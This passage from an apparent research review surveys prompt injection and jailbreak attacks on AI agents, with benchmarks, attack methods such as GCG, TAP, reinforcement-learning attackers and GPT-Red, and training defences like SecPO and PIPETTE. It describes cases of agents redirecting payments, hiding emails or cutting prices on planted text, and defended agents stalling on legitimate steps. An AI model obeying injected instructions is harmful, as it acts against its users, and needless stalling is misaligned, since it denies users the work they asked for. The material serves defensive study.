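| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000, if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000, if one exists |

The last two costs are statistical lower bounds, because finding no jailbreak in 1,000 random attempts is compatible with a success rate of up to about 0.3%. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that cyber was the weakest subject for Grok 4.5, at $24 per universal jailbreak. Fixes in one subject did not reliably carry over to others. Expert-designed attacks produced ten universal jailbreaks in biology against the earlier Grok 4.3 and none against Grok 4.5, but the newer model was no better in the other four subjects.

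The gap between the models is much too large to be explained by errors in the automated judges. In a check against human labels, the judges wrongly flagged 2.3% of harmless answers and missed 23.6% of harmful ones, so the counts are more likely too low than too high. False alarms also matter less here than in best-of-N attacks, because a universal jailbreak needs at least 54 successes out of 72. Familiarity may have helped Anthropic, whose researchers thank FAR.AI for testing earlier versions of their classifiers.

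The leaderboard does not measure whether the harmful answers were accurate or how often each model refuses harmless requests. The two strongest models could therefore have done well partly because they refuse too many harmless requests. The cost estimates also apply only to an attacker who already has FAR.AI's software, so they are more useful for comparing models than as actual prices.

Timm and colleagues call their standard a minimum because all 1,500 attacks are static; adaptive attacks would have been too expensive to run at this scale. Adam Gleave, who heads FAR.AI, also says in The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?* that the test is deliberately not the hardest possible. A model that fails is vulnerable to cheap, mostly public techniques that its competitors already block. Adaptive attacks may still defeat a model that passes. UK AISI's automated search, which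 was adaptive, defeated classifiers from both Anthropic and OpenAI, the two companies whose models passed.

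## How can content that an agent reads take over its actions?

An agent reads its user's request and outside content as one stream of text, so an instruction hidden in the outside content can redirect the agent during an ordinary task, such as paying a bill.

### From a request to a payment

One of the tasks in *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a widely used test environment for agents, is to pay a bill that the user has saved as a text file. An agent would handle it like this:

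1. The software gives the model a text that contains the developer's instructions, a description of each tool and the user's request.
2. The model outputs a command to read the file.
3. The software runs the command and adds the file's contents to the text.
4. The model reads the whole text again and outputs a command to send money, using the amount and account number from the file.
5. The software makes the transfer, and the model tells the user that the bill is paid.

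Injected text enters at step 3. Suppose someone has added a line to the bill telling the agent to send the payment to a different account. The model reads this line just before it chooses its next command. The banking software then receives a valid command from an agent that is allowed to make payments, and nothing in the command shows that a stranger supplied the account number.

Special markers in the model's input show which parts come from the developer, the user or a tool (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026, *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*). But the model processes the markers and the words between them in the same way. Training can teach it to give less weight to instructions in a tool's output, but nothing in its architecture enforces this.

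An agent can't simply ignore all instructions in the files and web pages it reads. It needs information from them, such as the account number on a bill, and some of the instructions are legitimate. A shop's checkout page, for example, may require it to log in first. The model therefore has to judge whether an instruction serves the user's request, and an attacker can write one that seems to.

Indirect prompt injections have also worked against production systems. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, cite six reports of this from 2024 and 2025, four of them by the security researcher Johann Rehberger.

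### How AgentDojo scores an attack

AgentDojo simulates four settings: an office workspace, the messaging service Slack, a travel agency and a bank. It has 97 user tasks, such as paying a bill, and a separate list of attacker goals for each setting, such as sending money to the attacker. It pairs every user task with every attacker goal in the same setting. The first version had 629 pairs, and version 1.2.1 has 949, according to *SecOPD* (2026).

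All the growth was in the workspace setting, which went from 240 pairs to 560. At least some of the new pairs came from *agentdojo inspect*, a modified copy of AgentDojo that added goals that involve stealing large amounts of data. Workspace now makes up 59% of the pairs, up from 38%, so overall success rates from the two versions aren't directly comparable.

The benchmark reports three figures:

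- **Benign utility** is the share of user tasks that the agent completes when there is no attack.
- **Utility under attack** is the share of pairs in which it completes the user's task despite the injection.
- **ASR** is the share of pairs in which it carries out the attacker's goal.

An agent can pay the bill and also send money to the attacker, so high utility under attack doesn't mean the attacks failed. A program checks the results by inspecting the simulated accounts, inboxes and files after each run. Debenedetti and colleagues avoided using a language model as the judge because an injection that fools the agent might fool the judge too. Using a program also avoids the judge errors that make jailbreak success rates hard to compare.

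In the first tests, the attack was a fixed message that told the agent to do the attacker's task before the user's. Against GPT-4o, it succeeded in 45.8% of the pairs of user and attacker tasks when it used no names, and in 47.7% when it addressed the model and the user by their correct names. Getting either name wrong cut the rate to about 23%. In the Slack setting, where attackers control much of what the agent reads, the rate was 92%. No attack got the agent to both book an expensive hotel and email out the user's personal data, which was one of the travel goals.

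More capable models were often easier to attack, partly because weak models failed at the attacker's task as well as the user's. A low attack success rate (ASR) can therefore reflect incompetence rather than robustness.

AgentDojo also has design flaws. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) shows that in the bill task, the injected text can replace the details the agent needs to pay. The agent then fails the user's task even if it resists the attack, which makes utility under attack look too low.

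### What other benchmarks add

InjecAgent, an older and simpler benchmark, gives the model one tool result that already contains an injection and checks the model's next step. It doesn't test whether the agent could complete a whole task. Running it many times takes little compute, so researchers often use it to train automated attackers. WASP extends testing to agents that operate a computer through its graphical interface.

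*AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) argues that AgentDojo's tasks are too predictable. By its count, only 6 of the 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan after seeing new information. A defence can therefore score well by making the agent choose a plan at the start and stick to it. Almost none of AgentDojo's files and web pages contain helpful instructions, so a defence that blocks every instruction in them loses little utility.

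AgentDyn has 60 longer tasks in shopping, software development and daily life, combined with attacker goals to make 560 pairs. Each task includes at least one helpful third-party instruction that the agent needs to follow. The table gives averages per user task.

| Benchmark | Tools available | Steps | Applications involved |
|---|---|---|---|
| InjecAgent | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| AgentDojo | 19.9 | 3.5 | 1.4 |
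| AgentDyn | 33.3 | 7.1 | 3.2 |

One filter that scans tool results for injections reduced GPT-4o's benign utility on AgentDyn from 53% to zero because it couldn't distinguish the benchmark's helpful instructions from malicious ones. Li and colleagues also put injections only where an outsider could plausibly write, such as in an advertising banner. In AgentDojo, some injections appear in the main text of a harmless person's website, where even a careful reader might take them for the owner's wishes.

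The tasks may be less open-ended than intended. Li and colleagues say that all 60 require the agent to plan as it works, but *AutoDojo* (2026) classifies 18 as fully specified by the user, 30 as leaving only details open, and 12 as leaving open which action to take.

### Fixed attack text

The attack that takes the least effort is a template, a standard message into which the attacker inserts a goal. It requires no access to the model and no search. Chen, Zhang and Tramèr (2026), in *Learning to Inject*, tried six templates on all 949 pairs. The best one succeeded 23.6% of the time against Gemini 2.5 Flash and 20.5% against GPT-4.1-nano, but only 1.6% against the newer GPT-5-nano.

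That drop is weak evidence of robustness. Li and colleagues think many newer models have probably been trained on well-known templates. An automated attacker built by Chen and colleagues still succeeded on 11.5% of the pairs against GPT-5-nano. In *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) surveyed 37 papers on attacks and found that 14 used automated optimisation, while tests of defences still relied mainly on hand-written templates.

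### Gradient search and tree search

Hofer and colleagues adapted two jailbreak methods to agents: GCG, which uses the model's gradients to choose tokens, and TAP, in which an attacker model writes and refines readable prompts. Hijacking an agent is harder than jailbreaking a model because the attacker must get the agent to call the right tool with the right details, rather than just produce forbidden content in some form.

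An attacker also may not know what the user will ask. Hofer and colleagues therefore tested "universal" injections as well as ones written for a single task. A universal injection a should work across many cases:

$$\max_{a}\; \sum_{i=1}^{k} P\big(y_i \mid C(x_i, a)\big)$$

Here xᵢ is everything else the agent reads in case i, and C inserts the planted text a at a place the attacker controls. P is the probability that the agent then produces yᵢ, the output the attacker wants.

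The GCG attack placed 15 adjustable tokens before the attacker's goal and 15 after it. It maximised the probability of a sentence in which the agent agrees to carry out the goal, which worked better than targeting the exact tool command. In the TAP attack, GPT-5 wrote the injections and a smaller model scored the agent's response from 1 to 10. The test used 80 pairs from AgentDojo. There were four separate searches for each pair or universal set, and each resulting injection was tried six times.

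| Attack | ASR on Qwen3-4B (%) | ASR on GPT-5 (%) | Hours per search |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG, single task | 23.0 | Below 1 | 1.5 |
| GCG, universal | 24.1 | Below 1 | 21.9 |
| TAP, single task | 44.6 | 4.5 | 0.6 |
| TAP, universal | 45.2 | 4.7 | 2.4 |

Tree search (TAP) was faster than GCG and about twice as successful against Qwen3-4B, a small open model. The comparison on GPT-5 is less even because GCG needs access to the model's weights. Hofer and colleagues could therefore only reuse GCG injections they had optimised on open models, while TAP attacked GPT-5 directly.

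Gradients seem to add little here. In tests on two of the four settings, replacing GCG's gradient-based choices with random ones raised the attack success rate from about 25% to about 33%. Gradients poorly predict the effect of swapping whole tokens, so a broad random search can do just as well.

GPT-5's low rates also understate how many tasks are vulnerable. Given four attempts, universal TAP succeeded at least once on 30% of the pairs, and single-task TAP on about 14%. An attacker who can plant text in many places, or try repeatedly, therefore has a much better than 4.7% chance of succeeding.

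TAP's success depended heavily on the attacker model. When GPT-5-mini wrote the universal injections instead of GPT-5, the attack success rate on Qwen3-4B fell from 45.2% to 10.7%. The attacker model's safety training sometimes interfered too, and a few injections included a warning to the target that they were malicious. The model that scored the attempts was also unreliable, and only 52% of the attacks it judged successful on Qwen3-4B actually succeeded. Such errors misdirect the search, but they don't inflate the final results, which come from AgentDojo's checks.

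Different injections worked on different models. Qwen3-4B often followed text that claimed authority to override its task. GPT-5 mostly ignored such claims or requested more details from the user, but it was more likely to follow an injection that looked like part of the job. In the bill task, for example, the planted text was disguised as the bill's payment instructions. GPT-5 flagged the account number as odd and requested confirmation, but still included the attacker's details in its plan. A filter for commanding language would probably miss this kind of injection.

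### Attackers trained by reinforcement learning

TAP improves its prompts during a search, but the attacker model itself doesn't change. Reinforcement learning instead updates the attacker's parameters so that it becomes more likely to write injections that work. A common method, group relative policy optimisation, has the attacker write several injections for the same goal and compares their rewards:

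$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_K)}{\text{standard deviation}(R_1,\dots,R_K)}$$

Rᵢ is the reward for injection i, for example 1 if the agent carried out the attacker's goal and 0 if not. Training makes injections with a positive Aᵢ more likely and those with a negative Aᵢ less likely. If one of eight injections succeeds, its Aᵢ is about 2.6 and the other seven get about −0.4 each. But if all eight fail, every Aᵢ is 0 and the attacker learns nothing. This is a serious problem against a robust target, where almost every early attempt fails.

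RL-Hammer, which Wen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025) introduced in *RL Is a Hammer and LLMs Are Nails*, deals with this by training an attacker against both the real target and a weaker model. The attacker gets some early successes on the weaker model, and the skills it learns there may carry over to the target. Once trained, it writes injections for new goals without further search. Chen and colleagues object that a real attacker can seldom add a weaker model to the system under attack.

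Training an attacker model takes many attempts. *Heads of Security* (2026) used RL-Hammer to test a defence, training an attacker with 8 billion parameters on 310 InjecAgent cases. The attacker generated eight injections per case in each of 40 rounds, or 99,200 in total. In an example from *Self-Reflection Fine-Tuning* (2026), a user asked an agent to open a recipe page that contained a request to transfer $500. The agent, Llama-3.1-8B, ignored the benchmark's original wording of the request, but after 20 rounds of training the attacker found a wording that made the agent send the money.

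Chen and colleagues' own method, AutoInject, does not need a weaker target. A feedback model compares each new injection with the best one so far and estimates which is more likely to work, so the attacker can learn from two failures if one seems closer to success. AutoInject reached 58.0% on Gemini 2.5 Flash, compared with 23.6% for the best template. However, it could make up to 260 attempts on each pair, while each template was a single fixed text, so part of the difference comes from the extra attempts.

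More recent models are also vulnerable to trained attackers. *Climbing the Hill* (2026) trains an attacker in stages, moving to the next target only if the attacker already succeeds against it occasionally. Against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra on AgentDyn, further training raised the attack success rate with ten attempts per case from 6.1% to 45.0%.

The same attacker then reached a 7.3% success rate in ten attempts against GPT-5.6 Sol, the most robust model in that family, without training on it. That is slightly higher than its starting rate against Terra, so training directly on Sol might raise the rate a great deal, but the researchers couldn't afford to try.

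### A public competition

People remain strong attackers, and the largest body of evidence about them comes from a competition with $40,000 in prizes, run by the security company Gray Swan AI with several AI developers and government institutes. Dziemian and colleagues report that 464 participants made 271,588 attempts against 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times. Of the 41 scenarios, 18 involved ordinary tools, 15 involved coding agents and 8 involved agents that operate a computer. The main results exclude a trial round that used four of the 41 scenarios.

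A successful attack usually had to make the agent take a harmful action and hide it from the user. In one scenario, the user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails. A planted marketing email causes the assistant to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. The user sees a normal-looking summary and misses the deadline.

Every model failed sometimes, with attack success rates ranging from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Because of the concealment rule, these figures understate how often the agents obeyed. Gemini took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, but only around half of those also met the other conditions for a successful attack. Attackers succeeded at least once against Claude Opus 4.5 in 13 of the 37 main scenarios, and the most vulnerable models failed at least once in every scenario they faced.

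Participants had more information than most real attackers. They could see the conversation so far, knew exactly which action to aim for, and watched the agent's response before revising their text. But they couldn't continue an attack over several turns. Most of the models ran with reasoning turned off, which may have made them easier to attack. In one comparison, replayed attacks succeeded 30% of the time on Kimi K2 with reasoning and 35% without it.

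Robustness depended more on the developer than on general ability. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 scored similarly on a test of difficult science questions, but their ASRs were 8.5% and 4.8%. Across all the models, the correlation between science scores and ASR was weak and not statistically significant. AgentDojo's early finding that more capable models are easier to attack therefore no longer seems a useful rule. It probably applied to models that could barely carry out the attacker's task.

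Dziemian and colleagues then replayed 2,679 successful attacks against every model. The 44 that had worked on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time on each of the other models. None of the attacks that had worked on Qwen3 VL 235B, an open model, succeeded on Opus. Attacks that worked on robust models thus transferred to weaker ones much more often than the reverse. Similarly, Hofer and colleagues found that GCG injections built on Qwen3-4B worked on larger Qwen models but had an ASR below 2% on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

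The successful attacks were also fairly reliable. Attacks on Claude and GPT models worked at least half the time when replayed on the same model, whereas best-of-N jailbreaks seldom worked a second time. One participant's template, which presented the conversation as a simulation, worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models with only small changes.

The table compares the main kinds of attack.

| Attack | Access | Reported effort | Transfer |
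|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed template | None | One message for all cases | Poor on newer models |
| GCG | Weights and gradients | 1.5 hours per single-task search | 22–36% within the Qwen family, mostly below 2% outside it |
| TAP | Queries and the agent's responses | 0.6 hours per single-task search | Universal version worked in a new setting on Qwen3-4B, but not on GPT-5 |
| AutoInject | Queries and whether the attack worked | Up to 260 attempts per pair | To some other tasks and model families |
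| RL-Hammer | Queries to the target and a weaker model | 99,200 training attempts in one set-up | Designed for new goals |
| People | Conversation and the agent's responses | About 31 attempts per success | 44–81% for attacks that had fooled Claude Opus 4.5 |

Most of these methods need feedback, which an attacker who plants text on a web page may never get. The attacker might first test the text on their own copy of the agent, but it then also has to work on the victim's version, where the files and the request are different.

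### Screenshots, memory, tools and other agents

Agents that operate a computer receive screenshots, so an attacker can also inject instructions through an advertisement or a sidebar on the screen. In the competition, these attacks had an overall ASR of 3.1%, compared with 4.8% for attacks on agents with ordinary tools. But Gemini 2.5 Pro was more vulnerable with screenshots (16.2%) than with ordinary tools (8.9%), so a model's resistance to injected text in one format doesn't reliably predict its resistance in another.

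Some agents save notes for later sessions. An injection that gets into these notes can affect the agent days later, when the original web page is gone and the text looks like the agent's own record. Wang and colleagues list an attack of this kind that needed no access to the model's internals. Tool descriptions are another route, because the model reads them before it does anything else. An outside company that supplies a tool can write a description that leads the agent to choose that tool over better ones or to use it harmfully.

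When several agents work together, an injection that reaches one can affect the others. Nagaraja, Bagari and Bahsi (2026), in *When Prompts Control Robots*, tested this with two simulated kitchen robots, Alice and Bob, both controlled by GPT-4o-mini. They added to Alice's observations a false notice that a mug and an egg were contaminated and had to be destroyed. Bob tried to break them in all five runs, although his own observations contained no such notice. When the notice was in Bob's observations instead, Alice never acted on it.

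The cause is again that the model reads everything as a single stream of text. One call to the model chose both robots' actions, and Alice's observations came first, so the model had already read the notice when it decided what Bob should do. Giving each robot its own call reduced the problem but didn't remove it, because the robots still shared a memory and a list of tasks.

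## Can a model be trained to ignore injected instructions?

Training can make a language model much harder to hijack without making it noticeably less useful. In one 2026 test, an attacker with 800 attempts per case hijacked a specially trained model in 8.8% of cases, compared with 78.8% for the best earlier defence of this kind. The method is adversarial training, with planted text in place of the pixel changes used against image classifiers. It is hard to find training attacks that are strong and varied enough, and to define how the model should respond to them.

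### Separating instructions from data

The instruction hierarchy, which OpenAI researchers proposed in 2024, ranks the sources of text a model reads. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) lists system, developer, user and tool output as examples of its levels. When two instructions conflict, the model should obey the one from the higher level. For example, a shop's developer might tell the model never to promise refunds. A user can't override that rule, and an email the model reads for the user can't override the developer or the user. But the model may still follow an instruction in the email if it serves the user's request, so it has to judge each case.

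StruQ, a defence from 2025, uses a simpler rule. It puts the user's request in one message and untrusted text in another with its own label, and trains the model to take instructions only from the user's message. The software that assembles the input controls the labels, so planted text can only imitate a trusted one.

Researchers create training examples by inserting an unrelated instruction into the text that accompanies a request. If the request is to summarise a film review and the inserted instruction is to list prime numbers, the right reply is the summary and the wrong reply is the list. StruQ trains the model to produce the right reply. Its successor, SecAlign, trains the model to prefer the right reply to the wrong one.

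Meta-SecAlign refines this recipe. Dhouib, Elliker and colleagues (2026), in *RAISED*, call the refined version SecAlign++. The undefended model writes both replies, each from an input that contains only one of the two instructions. The inserted instruction comes before or after the original text at random, so the model can't learn to ignore just one position.

These training attacks are static, and the resulting defence works mainly against static attacks. In *SecPO*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) tested Meta-SecAlign on SEP, a benchmark of short tasks with planted instructions. On the small open model Llama-3.1-8B, at least one of six fixed templates succeeded in only 1.8% of cases, but three adaptive attacks each succeeded in 85% to 95% of cases.

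### A better reference for preference training

Meta-SecAlign uses a common loss function called direct preference optimisation (DPO):

$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^{+}\mid x')}{\pi_0(y^{+}\mid x')} - \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^{-}\mid x')}{\pi_0(y^{-}\mid x')}\right)$$

The symbols mean the following:

- x′ is an input that contains an injection, and x is the same input without it.
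- y⁺ is the right reply and y⁻ the wrong one.
- π_θ(y | x′) is the probability that the model in training gives to reply y.
- π₀ is the undefended model, which stays fixed as a reference.
- β sets how strongly the reference counts, and is 0.1 in these experiments.
- σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1.

The loss falls as the right reply becomes more probable and the wrong one less probable, relative to the reference. Under ideal conditions, minimising it is equivalent to maximising a reward r minus a penalty for moving away from the reference:

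$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x', y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x')\,\|\,\pi_0(\cdot\mid x')\big)$$

The penalty is meant to preserve the model's abilities by keeping it close to the undefended model. But the undefended model often obeys injections, so on injected inputs the penalty also pushes the model being trained towards obeying them.

Chen and colleagues therefore replace the reference with an ideal one, π*. It would reply to an injected input exactly as it replies to the clean version, and it would reply to the clean version exactly as the undefended model does:

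$$\pi^{*}(\cdot\mid x') = \pi^{*}(\cdot\mid x) = \pi_0(\cdot\mid x)$$

Nobody has such a model, but its replies to the training inputs are easy to obtain. The researchers made each injected input from a clean one, so they can run the undefended model on the clean version. Substituting this into the DPO loss gives secure preference optimisation (SecPO):

$$L_{\text{SecPO}} = -\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^{+}\mid x')}{\pi_0(y^{+}\mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^{-}\mid x')}{\pi_0(y^{-}\mid x)}\right)$$

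Only the denominators have changed, and they now use x instead of x′. For a single example, both losses push the model in the same direction, but with different strengths. The strength is proportional to σ(−m), where m is the expression in the large brackets.

Suppose the undefended model's log-probability for the right reply is 40 higher than for the wrong reply on the clean input, but 20 lower on the injected one. At the start of training, m is 0 for DPO and −6 for SecPO, which gives strengths of 0.5 and 0.998. Later, the right reply's log-probability is 40 higher on the injected input too. For DPO, m is now 6 and the strength is 0.002, so training has almost stopped using this example. For SecPO, m is 0 and the strength has fallen only to 0.5.

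SecPO therefore works longest on the examples where the injection had the most influence. In one pair of training runs on Llama-3.1-8B, DPO lowered the average log-probability of the wrong replies to about −400, and SecPO to about −700.

The formal argument for the new loss assumes unlimited data and a standard statistical model of preferences, which the training pairs may not fit. The experiments are therefore better evidence for the loss than the formal argument is.

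### Training against a search

Chen and colleagues also replaced the fixed training attacks with stronger ones. They used PAIR, the jailbreak method in which one language model refines prompts against another, and adapted it to injections. For each training example, the procedure is as follows:

1. Insert an unrelated instruction into the text, using eight different templates.
2. Run the current version of the model on all eight inputs. A judge model scores from 1 to 10 how far each reply follows the injection.
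3. Give the scores and the judge's suggestions to an attacker model, which rewrites each injection.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the model has faced 240 injections, and keep the one with the highest score.
5. Compute the SecPO loss on that injection and update the model.

Training Llama-3.1-8B on about 19,000 examples took 18 hours on 16 high-end graphics processors. Chen and colleagues saved the attacks from this run and reused them to train Qwen3.6-27B, a larger open model. That took 7 hours on 8 processors because it didn't require searching for new attacks.

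The table shows attack success rates (ASR) on SEP. The genetic attack keeps a population of injections and repeatedly rewrites the best ones. TAP is the tree search described earlier, and PISmith trains an attacker model by reinforcement learning. The genetic attack and TAP had 800 attempts per case, and PISmith had ten.

| Model and attack | Meta-SecAlign (%) | Stronger training attacks, DPO loss (%) | Stronger training attacks, SecPO loss (%) |
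|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, genetic | 89.1 | 29.2 | 12.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, TAP | 84.6 | 31.9 | 12.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, PISmith | 95.1 | 23.5 | 7.0 |
| Qwen3.6-27B, genetic | 93.7 | 60.9 | 13.3 |
| Qwen3.6-27B, TAP | 90.1 | 46.5 | 12.5 |
| Qwen3.6-27B, PISmith | 94.0 | 6.5 | 1.8 |

Both changes clearly help. Judge errors are unlikely to explain the gains, since an attack counted only if all nine judge calls agreed, and a manual check of 1,024 outputs found no mistakes. None of the three attacks appeared in training, but PISmith is the most independent test because it trains a new attacker against each defended model. The other two are more familiar, since TAP extends PAIR and the genetic attack also relies on a language model to rewrite injections.

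### From short tasks to agents

The training examples contain no tool use, but the protection carried over to agents. Chen and colleagues ran the genetic attack on 80 pairs of user and attacker tasks from AgentDojo, with 800 attempts per pair. The attack succeeded on 81.3% of the pairs against undefended Qwen3.6-27B, 78.8% against Meta-SecAlign and 8.8% against SecPO. In these runs the software also repeated the user's request after tool results, which is itself a simple defence. The 8.8% is seven of 80 pairs, so the true rate for similar tasks could plausibly be between 4% and 17%.

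The training hardly changed Qwen3.6-27B's utility. Its average score across six benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics and instruction following rose from 88.9% to 89.1%. It completed 90.7% of AgentDojo tasks, up from 89.7%. On AgentDyn, where agents need to act on helpful third-party instructions, it completed 71.7% of tasks both before and after training.

All of this assumes that the software tells the model which text to trust. Labeling is easy for a page from an unknown website, but harder for a shared document that both colleagues and strangers have edited. If an attacker takes over a colleague's email account, the software may wrongly label the attacker's messages as trusted. Chen and colleagues also exclude cases in which the model must decide whether an instruction in untrusted text fits the user's request, which they consider an open problem.

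The attacks that still succeed often exploit this uncertainty about what the user's task requires. In one case, a user asked the agent to repair a programming environment. A project file listed an unrelated program as a requirement for passing the tests, and the agent wrote the program and ran it. On 1,838 realistic cases from the DTaP benchmark, 140 attacks succeeded against SecPO. In 75 of these, the agent also finished the user's task, so the user might have had no reason to suspect anything.

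### GPT-Red: an attacker that trains with its defenders

SecPO's attacker model doesn't learn from one training example to the next. OpenAI's GPT-Red, from July 2026, does. It is a language model trained by self-play, which means that the attacker and the models it attacks improve together. Each round goes roughly as follows:

1. Choose a defender, a task and a place where an outsider could write, such as the body of an email or part of a web page.
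2. Give the attacker a goal, such as stealing a password or deleting files. It usually also gets the user's latest message and the original text at that place.
3. Let the attacker test drafts on the defender and read the results.
4. Check that the final attack follows the rules. An invalid attack earns no reward.
5. Insert a valid attack and let the defender continue its task.
6. Reward the attacker if it reached its goal, and reward the defender if it ignored the injection and completed the user's task.
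7. Update both models by reinforcement learning.

The defender's reward discourages it from stopping work whenever something looks suspicious. Ordinary programs and language models check the validity of the attacker's changes, for example that the altered tool result still has the right format and isn't too long. Without these checks, the attacker could win by changing things that no outsider controls.

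Attacks succeeded more often when the attacker tested drafts one after another than when it made the same number of independent attempts. PAIR succeeded mostly by varying its attempts and gained little from refining them, so this attacker seems to make better use of feedback. It also often has access to the defender's token probabilities, which real attackers seldom have.

When Wallace and colleagues trained an attacker against a single defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow kind of attack. They therefore used many defenders, including earlier GPT models. In a test with nine fixed defenders, attacks that worked on one did not always work on the others, so the attacker had learned to exploit weaknesses specific to individual defenders.

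GPT-Red started from GPT-5.5, and its training used about as much computation as the reinforcement learning for OpenAI's recent main models. Wallace and colleagues call this the largest documented safety training run for a language model.

In one of the attacks GPT-Red found, text imitates the target model's own reasoning, and the target treats it as a decision it has already made. GPT-Red also attacked an AI agent that runs a real vending machine business in OpenAI's office. After practising on a simulation, GPT-Red got the agent to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, order a new item worth over $100 to sell for $0.50, and cancel another customer's order.

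### GPT-5.6 on attacks outside its training

OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 on GPT-Red's attacks. It used the weaker half of one set for training and kept the stronger half for testing. It also held out one dataset from each type of task, and all tasks in which an agent writes software. Across these tests, GPT-5.6 resisted from just over 50% to 89% of attacks. The largest reported gain was against attacks that imitate a model's reasoning. In a chat setting, GPT-5.1 resisted 5.2% of them and GPT-5.6 resisted 95.9%.

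Wallace and colleagues also reused the scenarios from the public competition that Dziemian and colleagues ran. On average, fewer than 4% of GPT-Red's attempts against GPT-5.6 succeeded. GPT-5.6 resisted all the human-written attacks from the competition, though the automatic grader wrongly counted one as a success.

The perfect score on human attacks is the weakest of these results, because those attacks are static and people wrote them against older models. In the competition, attacks on less robust models seldom worked on the most robust one. The 4% figure is more informative because it comes from an active attacker. But GPT-Red also produced the training attacks, so a weakness it tends to miss could be missing from both training and testing. The 4% figure is also an average over attempts, which is lower than the share of scenarios a persistent attacker could eventually break.

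OpenAI ran all these tests itself, and the comparison between GPT versions doesn't isolate the effect of GPT-Red, since the models differ in other ways and OpenAI had used earlier versions of the attacker since GPT-5.2. A smaller controlled experiment is better evidence that self-play helps. Defenders trained against a learning attacker became more robust in held-out tests than those trained against a fixed one.

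### When more attacks give a weaker defence

A successful attacker's injections aren't necessarily good data for training a defender. In *PIPETTE*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) used RL-Hammer and PISmith, two methods that train attacker models, to collect injections on 560 task pairs from AgentDyn. They then trained defenders on each collection and tested the defenders on 40 task pairs from AgentDojo.

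The table shows the results for Qwen3-4B, including those for PIPETTE, the paper's own method of collecting attacks. The last two columns give the worst-case ASR, the highest success rate among three attacks absent from training. Supervised training teaches the model to copy the actions of an agent that saw no injection. Reinforcement learning rewards the model for finishing the user's task without carrying out the attacker's.

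| Source of training attacks | Training pairs broken (%) | Successful injections collected | Worst-case ASR, reinforcement learning (%) | Worst-case ASR, supervised training (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RL-Hammer | 33.4 | 4,282 | 27.5 | 15.0 |
| PISmith | 68.8 | 7,132 | 47.5 | 12.5 |
| PIPETTE | 70.5 | 8,299 | 20.0 | 2.5 |

PISmith broke twice as many training pairs as RL-Hammer, but training on its attacks with reinforcement learning produced a much weaker defender. The same pattern appeared in both tests on Llama-3.1-8B. With 40 pairs, however, the only large gap is between 47.5% and 27.5%, or 19 hijacked pairs against 11. The other differences between the two methods are one or two pairs. The rates are high partly because He and colleagues chose pairs on which simple static attacks had already hijacked the undefended Qwen3-4B.

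Their explanation is that the attackers kept reusing a few strategies. An attacker might learn to claim that the user's task is already finished, then repeat that claim in thousands of wordings. RL-Hammer and PISmith both encourage variety, but they measure it by differences in wording or the randomness of word choice, which an attacker can increase by rephrasing a sentence or adding irrelevant text.

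PIPETTE instead rewards new strategies. A language model describes in general terms how each successful injection redirects the agent. A program turns these descriptions into lists of numbers and finds 32 basic strategies that can be combined to reproduce them. For each new injection, another language model then rates how fully the known strategies explain it. The diversity reward is

$$r = s\,(1 - E),$$

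where s is 1 if the injection succeeded and 0 if it failed, and E is the rating on a scale from 0 to 1. A successful injection that the known strategies explain almost completely, with E at 0.9, earns 0.1. One that they barely explain, with E at 0.2, earns 0.8. A failed injection earns nothing, however original it is. The program updates its list of strategies every 25 training steps and keeps the old ones, so the attacker can't profit from returning to an earlier trick.

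PIPETTE's collection was also the largest, so a large collection does no harm if it is varied enough. He and colleagues used the same kind of rating to test their explanation. The strategies in the RL-Hammer and PISmith collections soon stopped getting better at explaining unseen attacks, while PIPETTE's continued to improve. A lack of variety is therefore a plausible cause of the weak defences, but it isn't proven, because the collections also differ in size and sampling, and nobody has checked the ratings against human judgement.

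Supervised training made models more robust than reinforcement learning did in every comparison, but it also reduced their utility more. With RL-Hammer's attacks, it lowered the share of ordinary AgentDojo tasks that Qwen3-4B completed from 61.9% to 49.5%. PIPETTE therefore uses its own method to train the defender. Before each action, the agent checks whether the latest tool result contains an attempt to redirect it and whether its next step serves the user's request.

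The method also scores each token the agent writes by comparing the token's probability when the agent is told to ignore the injection with its probability when the agent is told to obey it. Unlike a single reward for the whole task, these scores show which parts of a failed attempt went wrong. After this training, the agent completed 65.0% of ordinary tasks.

On Qwen3.6-27B, the complete method reduced the genetic attack's success rate on the 40 pairs from 70% to 5%. SecPO allowed 8.8%, but this doesn't show that PIPETTE is stronger, because He and colleagues used a small attacker model with at most 248 attempts per pair, while Chen and colleagues used the much more capable Gemini 2.5 Pro with 800 attempts, on different pairs.

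### Copying the model's own clean behaviour

Dhouib and colleagues found that trained defences can make agents too reluctant to act on what they read. In one example, a user asked an agent to change a password, and a tool reported that it had emailed a verification code. The undefended agent read the code and changed the password. A defended agent stopped and asked the user for the code, although it had been told to complete the task without help. Preference training penalises following planted instructions in tool results but gives the model little practice in following legitimate ones.

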